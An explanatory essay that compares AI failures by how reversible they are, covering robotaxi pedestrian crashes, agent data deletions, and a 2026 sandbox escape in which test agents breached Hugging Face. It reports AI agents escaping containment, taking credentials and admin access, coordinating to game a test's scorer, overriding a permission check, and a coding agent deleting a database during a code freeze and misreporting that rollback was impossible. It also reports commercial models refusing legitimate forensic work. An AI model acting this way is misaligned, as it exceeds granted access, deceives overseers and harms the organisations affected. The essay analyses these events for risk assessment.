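# Physical accidents, sandbox escapes and security breaches: how much reversibility matters when AI failures are compared

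## Three kinds of AI failure, and what it means to undo one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems steer vehicles, move industrial robots, write and run software, and handle the records of companies and hospitals. Some of them are *AI agents*, which carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. When AI systems fail, a machine can injure someone, a program can get out of the computing environment that its operators built to contain it, or a company can lose its data or control over who sees it. The people who build, insure and regulate AI have to decide which of these failures to work hardest to prevent, and a common view puts physical mistakes first because nobody can undo them.

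### What the three failures are

A *physical-world mistake* is an error that affects bodies or objects, made by an AI system that moves or guides a machine, instrument or vehicle. Suppose a warehouse robot's vision software misjudges where a worker is standing, and the robot's arm swings into her and breaks her forearm. It would also be a physical-world mistake if the arm crushed a stack of crates instead. The definition includes software that only guides a person's hands, such as a navigation display.

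A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching anything outside it. A *sandbox escape* happens when an AI agent acts outside the sandbox its operators meant it to stay in, whether or not this causes harm. For example, an agent escapes without harming anyone if developers give it a programming exercise in a sandbox without internet access, and it finds a gap in the network settings and downloads a public web page containing a hint.

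An *enterprise security compromise* is unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, or the theft, alteration or destruction of its data. *Remediation*, a July 2025 blog post by Vanlightly, gives a real example. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had reported that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted his production database, the live one a business runs on, during a code freeze, when its instructions were to change nothing. No attacker was involved, but the case still fits the definition because an organisation lost data.

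These names describe different kinds of things. An injury is itself a harm. An escape means that an agent acted outside its containment, which may harm nobody. A compromise can be harmless or destructive, since an intruder may look around a server and leave, or may wipe it. Asking whether a broken arm is worse than a sandbox escape therefore compares a harm with an event that may or may not cause one. It would be fairer to compare the harmless download with a driverless car running a red light at an empty crossing. The categories also overlap. If the agent had gone on from the web page to break into a company's server, the episode would have been both an escape and a compromise.

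### Severity, probability and reversibility

*Severity* is how bad a consequence is once it has happened, regardless of how likely it was. *Reversibility* is how far the consequence can be undone, by whom, how soon and at what cost. A permanent consequence can be less severe than a reversible one. For example, a small scar on a finger is permanent but hardly matters. A month-long factory shutdown may end with every machine running as before, but few people would consider it less serious than the scar.

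The *expected loss* from a failure is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens. In an invented example, a robot breaks someone's arm in one shift out of 10,000, at a total cost of $50,000 each time, so its expected loss is $5 a shift. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance each shift of wiping a company's database and its backups, at a cost of $5 million, has the same expected loss. The company could pay for the injury many times over but might not survive the wipe. This small chance of a loss far larger than the usual one is called *tail risk*, and an average doesn't show it.

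### What recovery leaves behind

*Restoration* returns the affected person or thing to its earlier state. *Compensation* makes up for a loss by other means when restoration is impossible. *Interim harm* is what people suffer between the failure and the end of recovery, and *residual harm* is the harm that remains after recovery ends.

If a file is deleted at four in the afternoon and a technician restores it by six from a backup made at midnight, the clerk who needed it suffers two hours of interim harm. The residual harm is the loss of any changes she had made since midnight, which may be one line or a day's work.

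Such a good outcome depends on someone having made the copy beforehand. Lemkin read in the agent's output that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version of the database, was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back. Vanlightly compares this with the case of a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, who asked it to move his files into a new sub-directory. The command to create the sub-directory failed, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the move commands then destroyed the files one after another. The agent could not restore them when the user asked. Both accounts are second-hand, but the contrast does not depend on fine detail. Lemkin had a saved version to go back to and, according to Vanlightly's account, the Gemini user did not. Database engineers have standard ways to prepare for this. They log each operation before applying it, keep old versions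 unaltered, or store backups that programs can read but not change.

A backup doesn't help with a leaked medical record, because the hospital still has the record and the harm comes from other people having it too. The hospital can take the copy offline and pay the patient, but it can't make anyone forget what they read. Vanlightly makes the same point about a misdirected email, which can't be unread once the recipient has read it. The residual harm lasts as long as somebody remembers the diagnosis or keeps a copy. However, if reliable logs show that nobody opened the file before the hospital removed it, the patient is very nearly back where he started.

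The broken arm doesn't fit the common view well, because bone usually heals. The worker has weeks of pain and lost wages, for which her employer can compensate her, and she may regain full use of the arm or have a stiff wrist for life. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) classifies death and some injuries as irreversible but notes that minor injuries may heal. It describes damage to reputation or identity, which includes the disclosure of medical records, as difficult to undo fully. A physical injury can therefore do less lasting harm than a data leak.

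When a loss is purely financial, restoration and compensation are hard to tell apart, because one dollar is as good as another. A firm that recovers its stolen funds from an insurer is financially where it was. That is probably why Khan and Prithula put financial and occupational harm last when they rank eleven types of harm by irreversibility. Payment does not undo the disclosure of a diagnosis or an injury to a wrist. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when what people can do about it is not enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough, which makes it hard to judge a recovery from the published record.

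### Stopping a failure, correcting its cause, undoing its harm

When a company says it has fixed a problem, it may only have stopped it. An emergency switch halts a robot that has broken a worker's arm, but the arm is still broken. Cancelling an agent's passwords ends an intrusion, but any files the agent copied stay copied. Stopping a harm is worth a great deal when it grows by the hour, but it doesn't undo the damage already done.

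Or the company may have corrected the cause. Rewriting the robot's vision software protects the next worker but does nothing for the one whose arm is already broken. This distinction is easy to miss with software. Khan and Prithula, for example, write that data loss or a compromised system may be reversible "via backups or patches", without distinguishing between the two. A backup restores lost data, while a patch closes a security hole to keep out future intruders but doesn't recover what the last one took.

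Undoing the harm can also be confused with fixing its cause. Lemkin's rollback undid most or all of the harm but left the cause in place, so the rollback alone would not have prevented a second deletion the next day. Vanlightly's main complaint is that agent designers think about preventing errors but too little about recovering from them. He also doubts that an agent should carry out its own repairs, since it would be relying on the same false picture of the file system that led to the loss. The definition of reversibility should therefore include who does the undoing, because an agent might worsen a loss that a competent technician could reverse in ten minutes.

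### Why nothing is reversible in the strict sense

In a strict sense, every failure is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, accepts that every loss is irreversible because time is linear. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon when he could have worked, he cannot get the time back, and the clerk cannot get back the two hours she spent without her file. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) points out that in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, real processes are normally irreversible and complete reversibility is an idealisation. One could also argue the opposite, that people could undo almost anything with unlimited time and money. Neither view helps to rank failures, because each puts all or almost all of them in the same category.

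Part of the difficulty is that "irreversibility" has several meanings. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The distinction matters for AI failures because whether a database matches its state of last Tuesday is a matter of fact, while whether a worker with a slightly stiff wrist has recovered depends partly on what she needs the wrist for.

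A consequence is usually considered reversible if people can restore the features of the earlier state that they valued, within a relevant time and at a bearable cost, even if they cannot restore everything. Buhr and colleagues found parts of this definition in environmental science. Many researchers in that field call a change irreversible if it cannot be reversed within a given timescale, often a human one, and sometimes the label means that someone has decided reversal would cost too much. Others use the word for changes that can never be reversed, such as extinction. Of 91 articles that relied on the idea of irreversibility, 74.7% did not define it.

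Death is irreversible in the categorical sense. For lesser harms, the relative sense is the useful one, and each part of the answer matters. The clerk does not care that her recovered file may sit on a different disk, because she valued its contents. The patient valued strangers not knowing his diagnosis, and copying cannot restore that. A three-week recovery is tolerable for an archive but useless for a list of tonight's emergency patients. A large firm can rebuild its computers from nothing after an attack that would close a small clinic. Reversibility therefore depends on the victim and on the precautions somebody took or neglected, as well as on the damage. It also comes in degrees, which is why researchers have tried sorting the actions of AI agents on a five-level scale.

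Sunstein responds to this problem by asking what worries people who stress irreversibility, and he finds two concerns. The first is the loss of options, since it can be worth paying to keep choices open until more is known. *Irreversible loss* (Spiekermann, 2022) also gives open options as a reason for avoiding some irreversible losses, along with people's reasons to preserve certain goods and possible duties to later generations. Sunstein's second concern is that some losses are distinctive in kind, so no common measure captures them, though this does not make them infinitely valuable. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) treats the concept as relevant to public health and medical practice as well as environmental protection.

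Comparisons of AI failures can mislead when the losses differ in kind. Someone may rank a broken arm as worse than a wiped database and explain that the injury can't be undone. If the arm then heals, the database turns out to have no backup, and they still rank the injury as worse, their real reason was that it harmed a person's body. That may be a good reason, but it has nothing to do with reversibility.

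### The claim and the five questions

The claim to test is that the severity of an AI failure depends mainly on its reversibility. Khan and Prithula come close to it when they write that irreversibility "heightens its ethical severity because it removes the possibility of repair or compensation". Including compensation is an overstatement, since a patient whose secret is out can still collect damages. Khan and Prithula rank eleven types of harm by irreversibility, with bodily harm third, digital and technological harm seventh, and economic and corporate harm tenth, which is close to the common view. But they based the ranking on short descriptions of each type, not a count of cases, and they treat the duration of a harm as a separate factor.

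They also report that moral theories disagree about how much reversibility matters. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on total well-being, gives it great importance. Theories based on duties or rights give it much less, because on those views a wrong remains a wrong after someone has repaired the damage.

Saying that severity depends *mainly* on reversibility is stronger than saying that irreversibility makes a harm worse, which hardly anyone would deny. It implies that of two failures, the one people can undo less fully will usually be the graver. A failure that ended in full repair and still did more harm than a permanent injury would count against the claim. So would a failure whose worst feature was something other than its permanence. Five questions, the same for every case, bring this down to facts:

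1. What did the failure harm, if anything?
2. What did anyone restore, as distinct from stopping the failure, correcting its cause or paying for it?
3. How long did recovery take, and what did it cost?
4. How far could the harm have spread?
5. What did the failure show about later risk?

We can judge how reversible a failure was by what people restored, how fast and at what cost. Reversibility does not measure how far the harm could have spread or what risk remains. A robot arm can hit only the people within its reach, while Khan and Prithula note that individually minor harms can become severe when a system repeats them across a population. The agent that escaped its sandbox to download a hint left nothing to restore and nobody to compensate. But the escape revealed a hole in the sandbox, and the developers do not yet know what else could get through.

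## Driverless cars that hit pedestrians: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

In October 2023 a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, belonging to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. In January 2026 a robotaxi run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, and she got up and walked to the kerb. The Cruise car had been travelling at about 19 miles per hour and the Waymo car at 17. People commonly class both collisions as irreversible, so it matters why their outcomes were so different.

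### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The best evidence on the San Francisco crash comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He recommends assuming that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

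At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. As she crossed its lane, the robotaxi kept accelerating towards her, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in 2.6 seconds, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The woman then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

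The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver fled. She tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and landed in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of the robotaxi and 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The robotaxi's first braking command came only a quarter of a second before the impact, so it hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it moved off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before its final stop.

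### Which part was the software's own mistake

The police found the Nissan's driver most at fault, and the robotaxi would not have hit the pedestrian if the Nissan had not hit her first. Cruise's consultants at Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. Koopman, however, reads the details of the same analysis as showing that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane.

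A rough calculation makes his reading plausible. A car travelling at 18.4 mph and braking at 0.8 g, close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, needs about 14 feet to stop. That leaves about seven of the 21.5 feet for reacting, which the robotaxi covered in about 0.27 seconds. Hardly any human driver could start braking that quickly, though a computer perhaps could. Koopman notes that the industry regularly cites fast reactions as a reason to trust its cars.

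Nobody disputes that a software error caused the second movement. After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the car on the spot or pulled it over out of traffic, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the car's lidar, a set of laser sensors, could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. The software was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it drove on.

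A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body resisted its motion and made a wheel slip, which triggered a fault response. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking what had happened.

Cruise had designed the pullover as a safety measure, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for a person to look. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds and could see and hear the scene, but by then the car was already moving.

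Reversibility is a good guide to that decision. If the car had waited, it might have held up traffic for a few minutes, but driving off risked an irreversible injury. Waiting has its own dangers, because a stranded robotaxi can also delay an ambulance, but a car that has just hit something it can't identify should usually wait.

### The injuries, the recall and the end of Cruise

The San Francisco Fire Department reported finding a woman pinned under the car with "multiple traumatic injuries". In a statement released with the investigators' findings in January 2024, Cruise called her injury serious and hoped for her "ongoing recovery", so she was evidently still recovering almost four months after the crash.

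It is hard to say how much of the injury came from the Nissan, the robotaxi's impact or the dragging. Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made it much worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, wrote more cautiously that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

Cruise's remedy could only help people other than the pedestrian its car had hit. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect, and for software the remedy is usually an update that doesn't require a trip to a garage. Cruise stated that with the update its car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The recalled software dated back to October 2021, so the flaw may have been there for two years before this crash exposed it.

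Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a small fleet, that might mean once in several years. But federal regulators said Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). A fleet driving that much with Cruise's flaw could expect such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

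The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging when the company met with the agency the morning after the crash. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video over a poor connection but never mentioned the dragging aloud. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

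The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025), citing the recall and noting that Cruise had ceased business operations and that none of its driving software was still on public roads. Koopman argues that the poor disclosure, more than the crash, was the main reason the service had to shut down. Exponent had found no visible structural damage to the car. Cruise could repair its software within weeks, but it did not regain the trust it needed to operate.

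### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, describes how the girl in Santa Monica was hit on her way into school. She got out of the last of five cars queuing near the school and ran into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. An empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once.

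The child fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services, and she did not need an ambulance. Police said that first responders at the scene did not report any injuries (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026), but Waymo later told regulators that she had minor ones.

According to Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, Waymo wrote that its car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before hitting the child, and that, based on a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact.

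A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the energy it has at 6 mph, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

| Speed | What it refers to | Energy compared with 6 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mph | Waymo's figure for the Santa Monica impact | 1 |
| 7.7 mph | The Cruise car's top speed while dragging the woman | 1.6 |
| 14 mph | Waymo's modelled human driver | 5.4 |
| 17 mph | The Santa Monica impact if the car had not braked | 8.0 |
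| 18.6 mph | The Cruise car's impact | 9.6 |

On Waymo's figures, braking removed about 88% of the car's energy before it hit the girl, and the modelled human driver would have removed about 32%. The Cruise car had lost only about 5% when it hit the woman. The risk of severe injury also depends on the victim's age and height, where the car strikes her and how she falls, so a blow with five times the energy is certainly more dangerous but not necessarily five times as likely to break a bone. It also depends on what happens after the impact. The Cruise car dragged the woman at hardly more than the speed at which the Waymo hit the girl. A car at that speed may do little harm to someone it knocks aside, but it can badly injure someone trapped underneath.

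Waymo's comparison with a human driver also seems to start too late. It puts the human in "this same situation", which presumably means already doing 17 mph when the girl appeared. A careful driver passing a school at drop-off time might have been going more slowly. If the Waymo braked evenly from 17 to 6 mph, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at 15.9 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). A car doing 15 mph, the limit in the school zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site, would have stopped just short of her. This is a rough estimate, since real braking is never perfectly even. The Waymo was well within the 25 mph limit that applied where the crash happened.

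NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened a federal investigation into the same point, whether the car showed appropriate caution so near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. The NTSB's preliminary account, released in March 2026, gives no probable cause. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* mentioned the NHTSA investigation in November 2026 but reported no result. It is therefore undecided whether the Waymo made a mistake.

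The harm from driverless cars hitting pedestrians thus varies in how reversible it is. A collision can cause minor injuries that probably heal without treatment, or injuries that a person is still recovering from months later and that may never heal completely.

### Correcting a whole fleet

A software fix can reach every car that might cause the next injury. Waymo's trouble with school buses is the best-documented test of how well this works. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after first stopping for them.

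Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of August 2025, which reached the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software had a feature to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. After the release, a car correctly waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on. Waymo knew of no collisions, but NPR quotes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, about a Waymo that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

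Waymo corrected the fault quickly. It recorded the first known case on 22 September, decided on a special update on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers in twelve days. However, the fault had also reached those cars through a software update, two months earlier. A human driver who misjudges a school bus endangers the children at that stop, but a bad release can give every car in the fleet the same misjudgement on the same morning. A small error can therefore create a large risk even if no single case is severe.

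The correction may not have worked. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin district had counted 20 citations between the start of the school year and 1 December, the latest of them after Waymo said the update was complete. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while pupils were getting on and off buses, but according to the district, the company refused.

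On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding, this time after a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The November update had corrected the car's tendency to set off by itself, but it could not prevent a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

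In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car is cited only if someone catches the violation. A year after the update, neither the company nor the regulator had shown conclusively whether the update was enough.

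A second fault followed a similar course. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo driving systems that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The remedy was still under development. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on 17 November, after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". A regulator can therefore remove a hazard from a whole fleet at once without waiting for a correction, though this also stops the service.

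The school-bus fault appeared within days of the release reaching the fleet, because the cars met school buses constantly, and Waymo had updated every car eight weeks after the first known case. Cruise's flaw required a rare combination of events and may have gone unnoticed for two years. The faults a company can find and correct before anyone gets hurt are mostly common ones. A rare fault is more likely to be discovered through an injury, too late for an update to protect the first victim.

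### Injury rates and deaths

None of these cases shows how often driverless cars injure people. Waymo told NPR in December 2025 that, in the cities where it operates, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. It claimed to CBS News that its cars had five times fewer injury crashes of all kinds (an 80% reduction) and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, which agrees with the 92% figure. NPR reported that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. If they are, keeping them off the road would also lead to injuries.

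These numbers come from Waymo and predate the Santa Monica collision and the freeway recall. They are percentages, so they don't give the number of serious injuries per million miles, and they depend on how Waymo estimated what human drivers would have done on the same streets. They count only crashes, so they leave out cases where a Waymo passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Serious injuries are also rare enough that even the 100 million miles the fleet had covered by July 2025 may contain few of them.

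Cruise's record is a reason to be cautious about any company's own injury count. Cruise described the October 2023 crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. When NHTSA closed its file, it listed five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. The two counts may cover different vehicles or periods, but an injury rate calculated from the first would be much lower than one calculated from the second.

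Establishing the cause matters most when somebody dies. NHTSA's Cruise file lists no deaths. According to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Two weeks earlier in Los Angeles, a car hit a woman pushing a cart across the street and then swerved into a Waymo, according to the company's statement in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The woman was in critical condition.

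Neither account attributes the harm to an error by the robotaxi. But the first reports from San Francisco in 2023 blamed only Cruise's car, while Cruise at first blamed only the Nissan. Investigators needed the robotaxi's own data to separate its share of the blame from the Nissan driver's.

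## The sandbox escape that reached Hugging Face in July 2026

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a sandbox escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines within days. But the break-in disrupted OpenAI's research for weeks and led to a Senate inquiry and a lawsuit by the state of California.

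Both companies published technical accounts, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent one. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, finds OpenAI's explanation plausible but says outsiders cannot fully verify it.

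### From the first warnings to the disclosure

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can find and exploit security flaws in software. To see its models' full capabilities, it had left out some of the safeguards that its public products have. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software on OpenAI's research network and used them to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, this began on 8 July, and the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

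Hugging Face detected the intruding agents and shut them out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public on 16 July, when the company still did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network led its staff to begin shutting down the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and digital keys) among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

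OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents crashed an internal software service by overloading it, and OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its security tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again.

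### What Hugging Face recovered and what it could not

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. Hugging Face's first analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparations outside its network, in a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

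| What the agents reached | What they did | What Hugging Face could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Production servers | Ran their own code on 41 of them | It rebuilt the compromised machines |
| Credentials | Copied keys to databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system | It cancelled and replaced the affected keys |
| Private source code | Downloaded four collections of code and drafted a change | The change never reached production, but the code stays copied |
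| Customers' datasets | Accessed five, apparently connected with the test | It cannot undo the access |
| Private evaluation data | Copied some of it into a public dataset | Removing the public copy does not recall any downloads |
| Public models, datasets and software packages | Nothing that Hugging Face could find | It had nothing to restore |

The agents copied both credentials and data. Hugging Face could make the stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but it had no similar remedy for the copied data.

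Even so, the lasting loss is probably small. Much of the private data went to machines under OpenAI's control, and OpenAI has admitted what happened and can delete its copies. This leaves the victim far better off than if an anonymous thief had kept the data. The data that the agents copied into a public dataset is harder to account for, because anyone might have downloaded it. But the agents had encrypted at least one of the archives they uploaded, so a stranger may not have been able to read it.

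A test of AI models works only if the models haven't seen the answers. If another developer had found the leaked material and trained a model on it, that model's score would have overstated its ability. The test's makers could write new questions, which would take expert work but would give them a usable test again, even though the old questions would stay public.

Hugging Face verified that its software packages were clean, but it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. The second claim is weaker because an investigator can miss a change that left no trace in the logs. The first assessment was also incomplete. On 16 July the company was still checking whether the break-in had affected customers' data, and the later timeline added the five datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends such revisions if companies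 date them, because readers can then see what the companies knew and when.

### Who did the recovery work, and what it cost

Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock with outside forensic specialists. They also used AI to reconstruct the attack. The commercial models they tried first refused because the logs were full of attack commands and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. A small business without such specialists and computers would have recovered more slowly from the same break-in.

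Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check recent account activity. This might take each user a few minutes, but the total time could be large for a site with many users, and neither company's account of its losses includes that time.

OpenAI also had to repair its own network. According to Axios, the agents had read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to pass messages. OpenAI began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster (a group of linked computers) and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings.

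The interruption to research probably cost OpenAI more than these repairs. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the experimental model that had led the attack. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and safety work, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

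The delays were also partly due to OpenAI tightening its safeguards because of what its next model, Astra, could do, so it might have slowed down even without the break-in. Some of the money also bought better security, so it was not entirely lost. But a few weeks' delay is expensive for a company of OpenAI's size, and if the break-in caused most of it, the largest cost of the incident was probably temporary.

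Neither company has published a total cost. The only large public figure is the $100 million worth of computing resources that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. This was meant to help build future cyber defences, so it is not an estimate of the damage. Delangue also asked for the details of the attack so that others could study them. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

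### Why the harm stayed limited

The agents were trying to pass a test, and destroying Hugging Face's data would not have helped them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and looked for help elsewhere.

The reports differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the required answers by cheating and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get it to accept those answers as genuine. The version of the scorer OpenAI was using did not check how the agents got their answers, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

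On either account, damage was not the aim. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Some agents that came across the message board declined to take part, calling the activity unethical in their logged reasoning. But this restraint was not reliable. One agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

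Hugging Face's defences also limited the harm. The company detected and stopped the intrusion about a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, but not before they had reached sensitive systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's network to having administrator-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend response had been slow. In those first hours, the agents' goals limited the damage more than anyone's efforts to stop them.

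We can only infer what would have happened if the agents had aimed to cause damage. They had enough access to delete or corrupt data on some of the systems they reached. If they had done so, recovery would have depended on whether Hugging Face kept backups they couldn't reach. Tampering might have been worse than deletion. Developers download models and software from Hugging Face and build them into their own products, so a hidden change could have spread to companies that had never heard of the break-in. Hugging Face could have corrected its own copy in minutes, but each of those companies would have had to find and fix its own.

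OpenAI's alert of 19 July came eight days after the intrusion began, and activity on OpenAI's own network triggered it. If the agents had left that network alone, there would have been no alert, and a small firm without a security team might have discovered the break-in much later or never. Forlini mentions a bank or a hospital as more serious targets, and Mickens mentions the power grid and the stock market. The ExploitGym agents had little reason to attack a hospital, because they were looking for places likely to hold material about their test. But a different task could lead agents to such targets, where the same persistence would be much more dangerous.

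### Similar harm without a breakout

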